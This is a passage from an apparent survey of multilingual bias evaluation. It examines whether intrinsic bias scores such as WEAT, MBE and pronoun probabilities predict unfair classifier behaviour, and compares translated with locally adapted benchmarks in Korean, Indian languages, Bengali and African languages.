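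$m_i$ and $f_i$ are the masculine and feminine forms of an occupation, such as *doctor* and *doctora* in Spanish. $S_M$ is a set of masculine words such as *él* (he), and $S_F$ is a set of feminine words such as *ella* (she). The distance $d$ between an occupation word and a set is one minus their cosine similarity, averaged over the words in the set. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If *doctor* is at a distance of 0.62 from the masculine words and *doctora* is at 0.70 from the feminine ones, the pair adds 0.08 to the sum.

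The test uses 257 occupation pairs and ten pairs of gender words in each of four languages. Zhao and colleagues translated the English lists with online tools. For occupations with only one form, such as the Spanish *fiscal* (prosecutor), they used the same word twice. The scores were 0.080 for Spanish, 0.083 for English, 0.094 for French and 0.108 for German.

A high score doesn't always come from a stereotype. In English, occupations with separate forms for women and men, such as "waiter" and "waitress", average 0.114, and the rest average 0.048. Languages with grammatical gender have many more such pairs. Scores based on cosine similarity are also affected by how common a word is, and *doctor* tends to appear in text more often than *doctora*.

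### The probability of "he" and "she"

Newer models such as BERT do not have one fixed list of numbers for each word, but they can predict a hidden word. Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, hid the first word of sentences like "[blank] is a professor" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she":

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left|\ln p(\text{he} \mid t) - \ln p(\text{she} \mid t)\right|$$

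$T$ is the set of sentences, one for each occupation. The English set has 320 sentences, and its Chinese translation has 302 after duplicates were removed. Multilingual BERT scored 1.66 in English and 1.39 in Chinese, which means it typically made one pronoun about 5.3 times as likely as the other in English and 4.0 times as likely in Chinese.

Two of the sentences show how the score works:

| Occupation | Language | "He" | "She" | Score |
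|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | English | 0.53 | 0.17 | 1.14 |
| Administrator | Chinese | 0.68 | 0.16 | 1.45 |
| Performer | English | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Performer | Chinese | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

For performers, the model leans towards "he" in English and "she" in Chinese, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two directions. The lower Chinese average is also hard to interpret. The two pronouns together had an average probability of 0.65 in English but only 0.31 in Chinese, so in Chinese most of the probability went to other words. The Chinese character for "he", 他, can also refer to a person whose gender is unknown.

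Liang and colleagues then removed gender information from the model using only English words. The Chinese score fell from 1.39 to 1.22, but the combined probability of the two pronouns fell from 0.31 to 0.17, so the model also became worse at predicting that a pronoun belongs in the gap.

### Scores from parallel text

Translated templates can sound unnatural, and native speakers have to check them. Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages*, avoided both problems with parallel text, meaning existing texts with their translations. Their Multilingual Bias Evaluation (MBE) score takes three steps:

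1. Search the English side for sentences with masculine or feminine words, and collect their translations. Leave out sentences with both.
2. Have the pretrained model calculate how likely each translated sentence is.
3. Compare every masculine sentence with every feminine one, and count how often the masculine sentence is more likely.

The two sentences in a comparison may be about different things, so similar pairs count for more:

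$$\text{MBE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{m}\sum_{f} C(m,f)\,\mathbb{1}[A(m) > A(f)]}{\sum_{m}\sum_{f} C(m,f)}$$

$A$ is the model's likelihood for a sentence, and $C$ is the similarity between the two sentences. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the masculine sentence is more likely and 0 otherwise. A score of 50 means no overall preference. Kaneko and colleagues used translated TED talks and news, and tested one model in each language:

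| Language | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| German | 54.7 | 55.1 |
| Russian | 54.6 | 51.0 |
| Japanese | 54.5 | 51.0 |
| Portuguese | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| Chinese | 52.9 | 51.8 |
| Indonesian | 52.4 | 50.5 |
| Spanish | 51.4 | 51.7 |

All the scores are above 50, so the models slightly preferred sentences with masculine words. One passage of the paper wrongly describes scores above 50 as a bias towards women, which contradicts the formula and a later passage. *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings* (2023) repeats the mistake, but reports only the distance from 50. In Russian and Japanese, the preference nearly disappears when the text changes from talks to news, so the scores depend on the text as well as the model.

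The MBE score can also miss stereotypes. A model that prefers "He is a doctor" to "She is a doctor", and "She is a nurse" to "He is a nurse", by the same amount has learned both stereotypes but would score about 50, because the two preferences cancel out.

Native speakers translated 262 English sentence pairs about gender stereotypes into Japanese and Russian. To check the method, Kaneko and colleagues compared the resulting scores with those from MBE, machine translation and templates. The table shows the average distance from the human-translated scores for four Japanese and two Russian models. The last row, added for comparison, shows the distance when every model is given a score of 50.

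| Method | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| MBE | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Machine translation | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| Templates | 21.8 | 13.4 |
| Always 50 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Templates exaggerated the bias. For one Japanese model they gave a score of 88, compared with 53 for the human-translated pairs. MBE came closest, but in Japanese it was only about a point better than assuming that no model is biased. It also ranked the Japanese models differently, putting the second most biased one last. With 262 pairs, chance can move a score by about 6 points in either direction, so neither ranking is certain.

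Extending MBE to a new language requires no annotation in that language. But it does require parallel text and a pretrained model, and all eight languages were in the third class or higher of the six resource classes. The translations must also preserve gender. More than 80% of the German, Portuguese and Russian sentences did, but only about 60% of the Japanese ones, because Japanese writers often leave out the subject.

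The results also depend on the choice of formula. *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2024) tested models in Chinese, English, German, Portuguese and Spanish with four formulas. Changing the formula often reversed the results for the same sentences.

### Later stereotype benchmarks

Later benchmarks cover more languages and groups. Many pair a sentence such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" with the same sentence about men and check which one a model rates as more likely. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa and colleagues cite studies of bias in French, Filipino and Urdu, none of which Kaneko and colleagues covered. *EuroGEST* tests gender stereotypes in European languages and cites earlier sentence pairs in nine Slavic languages.

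Different tests can give conflicting results for the same group. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, tested models in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish, using direct questions about groups and a word-association test. Of the types of bias they studied, age bias was the lowest on the direct questions and the highest on the association test.

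*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) found that models represent the same stereotype more strongly in some languages than in others. Language explained 11.6% of the variation in scores after adjustment for each stereotype's baseline strength. The differences between languages were clearer for stereotypes about people from particular regions than for gender stereotypes.

*From Language to Country to Valence* tested six models on Reddit posts in late 2026. The models' choices between genders were most uneven in Spanish, while their choices for race and religion were most uneven in German. But the score measures how strongly a model favours one answer, not whether that answer is the stereotype. The posts also differ between languages, so the results do not show that the models are more sexist in Spanish.

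Even within one language, a model's level of bias varies. In *Contextual StereoSet*, every model's scores changed with context, such as the place, year or writing style given in the prompt. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) cites earlier research that found limited agreement between bias benchmarks. If two tests of the same model disagree, at most one can accurately predict the bias of a classifier built on it.

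### Hundreds of models and no reliable correlation

The main evidence on whether intrinsic scores predict unfair classification comes from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They studied the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the most common score for static embeddings. It compares two sets of target words, such as science and art terms, by how close they are to two sets of attribute words, such as masculine and feminine terms:

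$$\text{WEAT} = \sum_{t \in T_1} s(t) - \sum_{t \in T_2} s(t)$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ are the target sets, and $s(t)$ is a word's average cosine similarity to the first attribute set minus its average similarity to the second. The score is positive if science words are closer to masculine words and art words are closer to feminine ones.

The researchers made embeddings with many levels of bias, some stronger and some weaker than the original. They did this by changing the training text, for instance by removing some of the sentences that match a stereotype, or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. After each change they measured WEAT, trained a system on the new embeddings and measured the gaps in its precision and recall between groups.

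They trained hundreds of models, some to detect hate speech in English or Spanish and others for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) in English only. If WEAT predicted the gaps well, models with higher WEAT scores would have larger gaps. This happened in a few settings, mainly in coreference with one type of embedding, but most settings showed no correlation or a negative one.

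In Spanish, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no overall positive correlation for either women or migrants. In one of the few patterns in the gender results, higher WEAT scores went with smaller, not larger, gaps in precision when the embeddings came from fastText, a program that also uses parts of words. For migrants, a positive correlation appeared only in one narrow setting, and the researchers think it was probably noise.

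The Spanish part of the study is weaker than the English part because it has fewer data points and most of them are close together. The researchers also had to rebuild the Spanish word lists because an earlier version contained literal translations and its science and art nouns were almost all grammatically feminine, like *ciencia* (science) and *novela* (novel). Embeddings place words of the same grammatical gender closer together, so tests with the old lists partly measured grammar. For migrants, the new lists used first names, which are rare in tweets because users tend to write account names instead.

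A correlation of zero might mean that biased embeddings do not lead to biased classifiers, or that WEAT measured the wrong bias. The Spanish gender score used words for science, mathematics and art, which have little to do with whether a filter detects insults against women.

### Word lists matched to the task

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, tested the second explanation in English. They took the words for WEAT from the same data they used to test each system. For coreference, these were the occupations in the test sentences and pronouns such as "he" and "she". For hate speech, they were words typical of hateful and harmless tweets, and of tweets from or about each group. They produced 45 embeddings with different levels of bias and calculated rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1:

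| Task | Standard word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference (gender) | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech (gender and race) | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

Matching the words raised the correlation for coreference from almost none to strong, so part of the earlier null result came from comparing different biases. It made little difference for hate speech detection, the only one of the two tasks that is classification.

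Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ in how much they depend on single words. To resolve a pronoun, a system must link "he" or "she" to an occupation, and WEAT measures the same kind of link. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole sentence, since people also quote insults to condemn them.

There may still be a weak connection for hate speech. Stronger associations between a group and hateful words should move the precision and recall gaps in opposite directions, and all eight correlations for precision and recall had the predicted sign. These correlations are not independent, because a filter that flags more tweets usually gains recall and loses precision. Even the strongest correlation, 0.33, leaves about 90% of the variation in the systems' rankings unexplained, so an evaluator could not use the score to choose the fairer filter.

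Even with a strong correlation, a WEAT score of zero would not rule out bias in a model that uses the embeddings. In the coreference tests, embeddings with a score of zero still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1.

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue against expecting the two kinds of score to agree. They found no correlation between them across widely used language models, and cite supporting research from sociology and psychology. For example, a model may strongly associate surgeons with men, but a classifier built on it may still recognise every female surgeon if all the biographies mention operations. A classifier built on a model with no such association could still miss female surgeons because its training data included too few of them.

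### Five Spanish embeddings

The biography dataset from Zhao and colleagues is one of the few that can be used to compare the two kinds of score outside English. Its task suits the comparison because inBias and the classifier both involve gender and occupation.

The researchers had several versions of each language's embeddings because they aligned them, which means mapping the words of one language into the number space of another so that translations end up close together. They aligned Spanish to German, French, English, and an English version from which they had removed some gender bias. For each version, they calculated inBias and trained a classifier to predict occupations. The table compares inBias with the average gap per occupation, in percentage points:

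| Spanish embeddings | inBias | Rank | Occupation gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned to German | 0.0634 | 1 | 5.51 | 2 |
| Aligned to French | 0.0642 | 2 | 4.32 | 1 |
| Aligned to English with less gender bias | 0.0665 | 3 | 5.61 | 3 |
| Not aligned | 0.0803 | 4 | 6.56 | 4 |
| Aligned to English | 0.0889 | 5 | 7.13 | 5 |

Only the first two versions change places. The rank correlation uses the difference $d$ between a version's two ranks, and the number of versions $n$:

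$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (1 + 1)}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.8 for the five English embeddings, but only 0.5 for both German and French. In those two languages, the version aligned to English has the highest inBias and the largest gap. Without that version, the correlation among the other four is exactly zero in German and French, but still 0.8 in Spanish.

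These results do not overturn the wider null result. If the five versions were ordered at random, a correlation of 0.9 or more would occur once in 24 attempts. Four of the five are transformations of the same Spanish embeddings, so they are not separate systems. All five were also tested on the same biographies, so an unusual group of female nurses, for example, could affect every gap. The largest and smallest gaps differ by only 2.8 points, while a perfectly fair classifier would show a gap of about 4 points on this test by chance.

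Together with the coreference results, the Spanish example suggests that word distances can carry some information about a system's bias when the task itself connects gender with occupations. The example covers only one task and provides no evidence about hate speech, migrants or religion.

A score for one model also cannot be used for another, so a developer would have to test the model that the classifier uses. German has the highest inBias of the four languages before alignment. But when Zhao and colleagues replaced the static embeddings with multilingual BERT, the German occupation gap fell from 10.4 to 4.9 points, below the French and English gaps.

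### Language models that classify from a prompt

When a large language model classifies texts from a prompt, without further training, its existing biases might have more influence on its answers.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested this in English with Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models, using the same coreference sentences as the studies above. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the sentence contained "he" rather than "she". They measured this first by having the model continue the text, and again by giving it a multiple-choice question. The correlation between the two sets of measurements was at least 0.94 for every model.

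This finding is compatible with the earlier null results because it addresses a different question. Sivakumar and colleagues calculated the correlation across occupations within each model, so it would still be 1 if a prompt halved the bias for every occupation. The correlation shows that a model that links carpenters to men continues to do so after prompting, but it is not evidence that a model with a lower intrinsic score will be fairer than another model.

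The published averages allow a rough comparison between models. The table shows the average size of the bias across occupations, in percentage points, first with plain text and then with a prompt that included three examples:

| Model | Plain text | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 |

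The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.4. Llama 3 8B has the highest bias on plain text but the second lowest after prompting. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion. The results for prompts without examples do not help, because the published rows for Llama 3 8B and Mistral are identical, probably by mistake.

*Bias in Language Models* (2024) found less encouraging results with more realistic tasks. It compared three short bias tests with three writing tasks, such as writing children's bedtime stories, on seven models. The model that was least biased on the short tests was also least biased on the writing tasks only as often as expected by chance. This study also used only English and did not test classification.

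Gamboa and colleagues searched for the internal units, or neurons, behind stereotyped answers in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They used sentence pairs to find these neurons, then switched them off and measured the effect with questions about two people that cannot be answered from the information given. The correct answer is always "unknown", and the score rises when a model names the stereotyped person instead.

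| Model | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 85% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 22% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 26% |

This is better evidence than a correlation, because it comes from changing something inside the model and observing the result. It suggests that the model's scores on the sentence pairs and on the questions partly depend on the same neurons. However, a model so damaged that it answered at random would also score zero. The questions are closer to a real task than the sentence pairs, but they are still a stereotype test, so the experiment doesn't show whether a German hate-speech filter would make fewer unfair mistakes.

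*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the findings as mixed, citing weak correlations for fine-tuned models and stronger ones for prompted models and text generation. None of these newer studies compares intrinsic scores with the error rates of a non-English text classifier. The direct evidence for languages other than English therefore still comes mainly from tests on Spanish hate speech and on Spanish, German and French biographies, all of which used static embeddings that most developers have since replaced.

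### Languages without labelled task data

Developers can use an intrinsic dataset as a first search for problems. If a model strongly associates Muslims with violence in Urdu, a developer has good reason to test an Urdu hate-speech filter built on it with posts about Muslims before posts about other groups. Developers can also use the score to see whether an attempt to remove a stereotype from the model has changed it, as long as they check that the model still understands the language.

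A bias score for the pretrained model cannot replace the classifier's error rates, and a low score is not a reason to skip further tests. The model may have little bias, may process the language too poorly to show bias, or may have a bias that the word list does not cover. Comparing scores between languages is even less reliable, because the texts, word lists and often the models differ.

A word-based score is most useful for a task that depends on the same words, such as predicting occupations. For hate speech, even matched word lists gave little useful information in English, and there is no evidence that they work better in languages with less data.

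A developer with no labelled text in a language may still have a classifier transferred from English. Counterfactual pairs are then a better substitute for labelled text than an intrinsic score, because they test the classifier's own outputs and need no correct labels. They can show whether a filter reacts to the word for a group, but not how often it makes mistakes on real posts.

Even a small labelled set would help with that. If a filter misses about 30% of hateful posts, 160 hateful posts about each of two groups are enough to measure the difference in miss rate between the groups to within about 10 percentage points. That is too imprecise to detect a small gap, but it would reveal a filter that misses 20% of the abuse against one group and 50% against the other.

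## Translated tests, local tests and audits in low-resource languages

A developer who needs a fairness test in a language that has none can translate an English test or write a new one with people who know the language. Translation is cheaper and makes results easier to compare across languages. A local test is more likely to cover the groups that local people are prejudiced against and the words they use about those groups.

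Of the 106 papers that Gamboa and colleagues reviewed, 35 adapted an existing test, 45 wrote their own and 26 combined the two.

Outsiders often can't tell how well a test fits the local culture. Only 45 of the 124 benchmarks (36%) come with an explicit account of the cultural choices behind them. For another 65, the only sign of such choices is that local annotators or experts took part, and for the remaining 14 there is no sign that culture was considered. In about half of the benchmarks, the researchers did much of the writing or translating themselves, so the tests may cover only the prejudices those researchers knew about.

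### Groups and words that do not transfer

Some demographic groups in English tests are less relevant in other countries. Researchers in Sweden and South Korea merged race, ethnicity and nationality into one category. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) explain in *KoBBQ*, a Korean bias test, that the distinction between them is vague in South Korea, which is ethnically homogeneous compared with the United States. A translated test about Black and white Americans would show little about how a Korean classifier treats people with ties to North Korea or China.

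Other groups are missing from English tests. Caste is the best-known example, and even a list of castes made for one country may not work well in another. Ramesh and colleagues point out that India and Nepal have caste systems with similar roots but different names for the castes. Korean researchers have added categories for pregnancy, marital status and family structure.

Tests for religious bias also need to compare locally relevant groups. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (Das, Guha and Semaan, 2025) puts the Bengali-speaking population at 70% Muslim and 28% Hindu. A translated test that compares Muslims with Christians or Jews would miss the main religious division among Bengali speakers.

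A stereotype can also be about different groups in different countries. The American test that Jin and colleagues adapted associates drug use with poor people, whereas the South Korean stereotype associates it with rich people. If the test were translated literally, a model that had learned the Korean stereotype would appear to give answers that go against the stereotype.

Individual words cause smaller problems. The Korean test replaces Walmart with E-Mart, a local chain, and rugby with basketball. Some items have no equivalent. French researchers dropped sentences that linked gay people with pink and cooking, because these stereotypes didn't make sense in France.

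Gender identities are harder to translate because cultures divide them differently. Ramesh and colleagues mention the Aravanis of India and the Māhū of Hawaii, who fall outside the categories of man and woman. The Acault of Myanmar do not treat being transgender, cross-dressing and homosexuality as separate categories, so a translator would have no exact equivalent for the English "gay man" or "trans woman". Of the 106 papers in Gamboa and colleagues' survey, 72 use only male and female terms, 18 include non-binary people and eight include transgender people.

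### Fourteen templates in six Indian languages

For *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram translated an English test of pretrained models into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Marathi, Punjabi and Gujarati. The test has 14 templates, such as "[person] likes to [blank]". They worked in three steps:

1. They translated the templates with Microsoft's Bing translator, and native speakers corrected the results.
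2. They chose surnames typical of each language's speakers and used these to select women's and men's first names from a public list.
3. They had a model fill the blank for each name and checked whether its suggestions differed significantly between women and men.

Some Hindi templates needed two versions because Hindi verbs change with the person's gender, so a model may suggest different words only to fit the verb. The score runs from 0 (no gender bias) to 1 (complete bias). XLM-R, a multilingual model, scored 0.78 in English, 0.83 in Hindi and 0.94 in Bengali. Bengali verbs do not change with gender, so grammar cannot explain all of the increase over English.

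The templates worked in six languages because they contain almost nothing specific to a culture. For the same reason, they cannot reveal a prejudice that depends on a local situation, such as a marriage negotiation or an application for a reserved university place. They also cover only gender. The researchers note that most Indian surnames indicate caste, religion and culture, so an evaluator could try adding surnames to the same templates to test for caste bias.

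Despite these limits, machine translation was useful for reducing bias. The researchers swapped the genders in 20,000 English sentences about India, translated them and used them for further training. Training on the English sentences alone lowered XLM-R's average score in the six Indian languages from 0.89 to 0.85, while training on the translations lowered it to 0.77. The sentences only had to mention women and men equally often in the same contexts, so they did not need to represent local prejudice accurately.

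### The same models on translated and adapted Korean questions

The most direct comparison of a translated test with an adapted one comes from Jin and colleagues. Their starting point was BBQ, an American set of multiple-choice questions. One item describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. Without further information, the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score for these ambiguous items is:

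$$\text{Bias} = \frac{n_s - n_r}{n}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of answers that follow the stereotype, $n_r$ is the number that reverse it, and $n$ is the total number of questions. A model that always answers "unknown" scores zero. In a second version, the text states who had trouble with the phone, so a wrong answer may be a comprehension error rather than bias.

Jin and colleagues removed 48 American templates that did not fit South Korea. Their final set has 268 templates: 107 with the original groups, 42 with different groups and 119 new ones. They tested six models on this version and on a machine translation of the American original. The table shows the results for the templates with the original groups, where the stereotype is the same in both versions:

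| Model | Bias, adapted | Bias, machine-translated | Accuracy on clear questions, adapted | Accuracy on clear questions, machine-translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 Instant | 0.296 | 0.205 | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.183 | 0.120 | 80% | 66% |
| Claude 2 | 0.151 | 0.105 | 81% | 64% |
| CLOVA X | 0.048 | 0.043 | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 95% | 86% |
| KoAlpaca | 0.018 | 0.010 | 43% | 42% |

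All six models appeared less biased on the machine translation. Their comprehension of it was also worse, which probably explains part of the difference. For the templates with different groups, five of the six models again appeared less biased on the translated version.

The new templates produced the highest bias in ambiguous questions. They cover four dimensions that the American test lacks: region of origin within South Korea, education, family structure and political orientation. One item tests the belief that people from Chungcheong Province are slow. The models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison still shows how a poor translation can hide bias.

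*MBBQ* (2024), a compromise between translation and local writing, is a hand-checked translation of part of the same American test into Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. It keeps only stereotypes that hold in all four languages, including English, so the Turkish test misses prejudices found only in Turkey. It also adds control questions that use first names instead of group terms. If a model fails these too, the cause is probably poor comprehension.

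Translation also affects tests of general ability. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) describes a 31-language benchmark on which some models' scores differed by more than 20 percentage points between local and translated questions. It also cites an analysis of over 2,000 benchmarks in which local ones matched people's preferences better, but cautions that the analysis did not control for the models' general strength.

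### Lower scores after translation

*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) examines why translated bias tests often give lower scores than the English originals. Kumar used Google Translate to translate 362 English items into seven languages and tested ten small and medium-sized open models. Each item pairs a sentence that matches a stereotype with one that contradicts it. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability.

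| Language | Average score | Items on which the stereotype wins | Items with the same choice as in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.536 | 63% | — |
| Spanish | 0.528 | 57% | 63% |
| French | 0.519 | 57% | 62% |
| Chinese | 0.517 | 54% | 58% |
| Arabic | 0.516 | 56% | 59% |
| Korean | 0.510 | 54% | 56% |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 54% | 57% |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 51% | 54% |

Rewording a test can change its score even when the language stays the same, so Kumar also reworded the English items. This typically changed the average by 0.008. The drops in Hindi, Swahili and Korean were clearly larger than this, but the drop in Spanish was not.

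Despite the lower averages, the models' preferences were about as strong in other languages as in English. Their scores were about as far from 0.5, but on different items. Suppose a model scores 0.70 and 0.60 on two English items, and 0.35 and 0.65 on the Hindi versions. The average falls from 0.65 to 0.50, but the average distance from 0.5 is 0.15 in both languages. The Hindi score of 0.35 shows a strong preference for the sentence that contradicts the American stereotype. That stereotype may or may not be the prejudice that matters in India.

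Poor translation explains only a small part of the drop. A language model judged 69% of the translations fully faithful, and on these the drop beyond the effect of rewording was 0.018, compared with 0.020 on all items. Some errors were obvious, such as the name Ebony being translated as ebony wood, but the model may have missed subtler changes of meaning that a native speaker would notice.

Kumar also wrote 21 items in the target languages about caste, tribal affiliation and labour migration, but they have no English equivalents and were not part of the comparison. A larger set of locally written items would be needed to show whether the models are biased differently in Hindi or just respond differently to translated sentences.

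*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, which also used translated prompts, found the opposite pattern. In its debate prompts, stereotyping increased in languages with fewer resources, including Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin. The results may differ because Kumar's test let a model show no preference between two sentences, while the debate prompts required it to choose one group for the "modern" role and another for the "stereotyped" one. A developer who relied on only one of these tests could draw the wrong conclusion about Swahili.

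### Thirteen Bengali sentiment tools

All these comparisons test language models on stereotypes. The most detailed evidence on classifiers in a low-resource language comes from Bengali. In *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, Das, Guha and colleagues (2024) searched two public software collections for Bengali sentiment tools. They found 33 and could use 13. Four were ready to run, and the researchers trained the other nine from the developers' code and data.

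They tested the tools with a local dataset called BIBED. It consists mainly of counterfactual pairs, some from real sources such as Wikipedia, Bengali literature and legal documents, and others from templates:

| Dimension | Groups | Pairs that name the group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women and men | 25,396 |
| Nationality | Bangladeshis and Indians | 13,528 |
| Religion | Hindus and Muslims | 11,724 |

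In another 8,834 pairs, dialect is the only clue to nationality. For example, Bangladeshis usually call water *pani*, while Indian Bengalis call it *jol* (one passage of the paper reverses the two). The dataset also has unpaired sentences that suggest gender or religion through names and family terms.

Das and colleagues converted each tool's output to a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They counted a tool as biased if it gave one group significantly higher scores in at least eight of ten separate parts of the data. In the 2025 follow-up, Das, Guha and Semaan trained two pretrained models on each of 19 Bengali sentiment datasets, which gave 38 classifiers. The follow-up counts below are calculated from its published percentages:

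| Group with higher scores | 13 tools | 38 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 9 |
| Men | 4 | 23 |
| Hindus | 4 | 9 |
| Muslims | 5 | 23 |
| Bangladeshis | 10 | 19 |
| Indians | 2 | 10 |

Most systems were biased on each dimension, but not all in the same direction. The 13 tools were almost evenly divided in which gender and religion they favoured, whereas the later classifiers mostly favoured men and Muslims. Only the preference for Bangladeshis was clear in both audits. Developers therefore need to test the particular tool, because results for other Bengali tools do not reliably predict its biases.

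The counts do not measure how large the biases are, because each tenth of the gender data still has about 2,500 pairs, enough to make a very small but consistent difference statistically significant. Individual pairs can also be misleading. One tool scored "I talked to elder sister yesterday" 0.00003 with the Hindu word for elder sister and 0.99 with the Muslim word, but over the whole dataset it scored sentences about Muslims lower.

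The tools also scored the same sentences differently. For each group, Das and colleagues compared the average scores of all 78 pairs of tools and found significant differences in about 75. Neither audit measured accuracy, so some of the biased tools may simply be bad at recognising sentiment in Bengali.

Neither audit found a significant link between a tool's bias and its developers' gender, religion or nationality, but the first had this information for only seven tools, too few to rule out a link. In the follow-up, classifiers built on BanglaBERT, a model made for Bengali, were generally less biased than those built on multilingual BERT. This agrees with the earlier sentiment tests, in which multilingual pretraining was the main source of extra bias. But no training dataset was free of bias, and those that showed little bias on one dimension often showed more on another.

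BIBED leaves out *hijra* people (a South Asian gender identity outside the male-female division), Buddhists, Christians and Bengalis who live outside Bangladesh and West Bengal. Nationality also overlaps with religion, because most Bangladeshis are Muslim and most people in West Bengal are Hindu. A low score for *jol* could therefore reflect nationality or religion.

There appears to be no comparable audit of sentiment tools for Hindi, Filipino, Indonesian, Swahili, Hausa or Amharic. Hindi does have the bail cases described earlier and two sets of hate-speech test sentences.

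### Target labels in African hate-speech data

For African languages, the best starting point is a collection of hate speech. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AfriHate*, collected tweets in 15 languages, including Hausa, one of the widely spoken languages with no benchmarks in Gamboa and colleagues' survey. Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral. For hateful tweets, they also recorded the kind of trait attacked:

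| Trait attacked | Swahili | Amharic | Kinyarwanda | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 2,799 | 902 | 94 | 32 |
| Politics | 233 | 1,247 | 1,096 | 0 |
| Religion | 336 | 130 | 10 | 38 |
| Gender | 117 | 15 | 24 | 2 |
| Disability | 112 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Other | 501 | 199 | 0 | 0 |

The table supports using local data. Politics is the most common target of hate in the Amharic and Kinyarwanda data, but Multilingual HateCheck includes no political groups. A direct translation of that test would not cover most of the hate in the Kinyarwanda data.

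An evaluator can use the labels to check whether a filter misses some kinds of hate more often than others. Swahili has enough data for a rough comparison. If the test set has the same mix as the whole collection, it contains about 420 tweets with ethnic hate and 50 with religious hate. At a miss rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points for the difference in miss rates between ethnic and religious hate, and 22 points for the difference between ethnic and gender-based hate.

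Three features of the labels limit what an evaluator can test:

- Ethnicity is a dimension, not a group. The Hausa labels do not distinguish hate against Igbo people from hate against Fulani people, so they cannot show whether a filter protects one better than the other.
- Neutral tweets have no target labels. An evaluator cannot calculate how often a filter deletes harmless posts about a particular group.
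- The labels do not describe the authors, so the data cannot show whether a filter treats users of different ethnicities equally.

Some published numbers also need checking. For example, the Hausa data has 343 hateful tweets but only 72 target labels, although every hateful tweet is supposed to have at least one.

In some languages, filters detect hate speech too poorly for a fairness test to be useful. The collection has only 150 hateful tweets in Yorùbá. A classifier trained on all 15 languages had an F1 score of 12 for hateful tweets in Yorùbá, compared with 88 in Swahili.

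More precise group labels exist for Nigeria. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) trained a Nigerian hate-speech model to predict which of eight communities a post targets, then used it to select users for an experiment. In a manual check of 50 selected users, about 80% had clearly posted, shared or liked ethnic hate. Repeating the check for each community would show whether the model wrongly selects people more often when they discuss some communities than others.

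Older African datasets usually have less detail. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes a collection of Amharic Facebook posts labelled only as hate or free speech. A classifier reached 97.9% accuracy on it, but researchers cannot tell from these labels whether the mistakes fall mainly on one group.

How researchers collect posts affects which groups they can test. *HateDay* (2024) uses tweets that represent a single day on Twitter, and compares the targets of the hateful tweets that classifiers missed with the targets of all hateful tweets. Hate based on gender often makes up a larger share of its hateful tweets than of existing datasets, and hate based on religion makes up a smaller share. A dataset built from religious keywords could therefore overrepresent religious hate and contain too few examples of other kinds, such as hate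 based on gender.

### Dialects, slang and mixed languages

A word can be harmless in one region and insulting in another. Muhammad and colleagues give the example of *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A filter that treats it as an insult everywhere will delete friendly messages by northerners. Labeling each message with where its writer comes from would let an evaluator measure this error.

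The dialect pairs in BIBED come closest to such a test because they keep the meaning constant and change only the regional vocabulary. However, the counts of biased tools combine these pairs with pairs that name a nationality, so they don't show how much of the bias comes from dialect alone.

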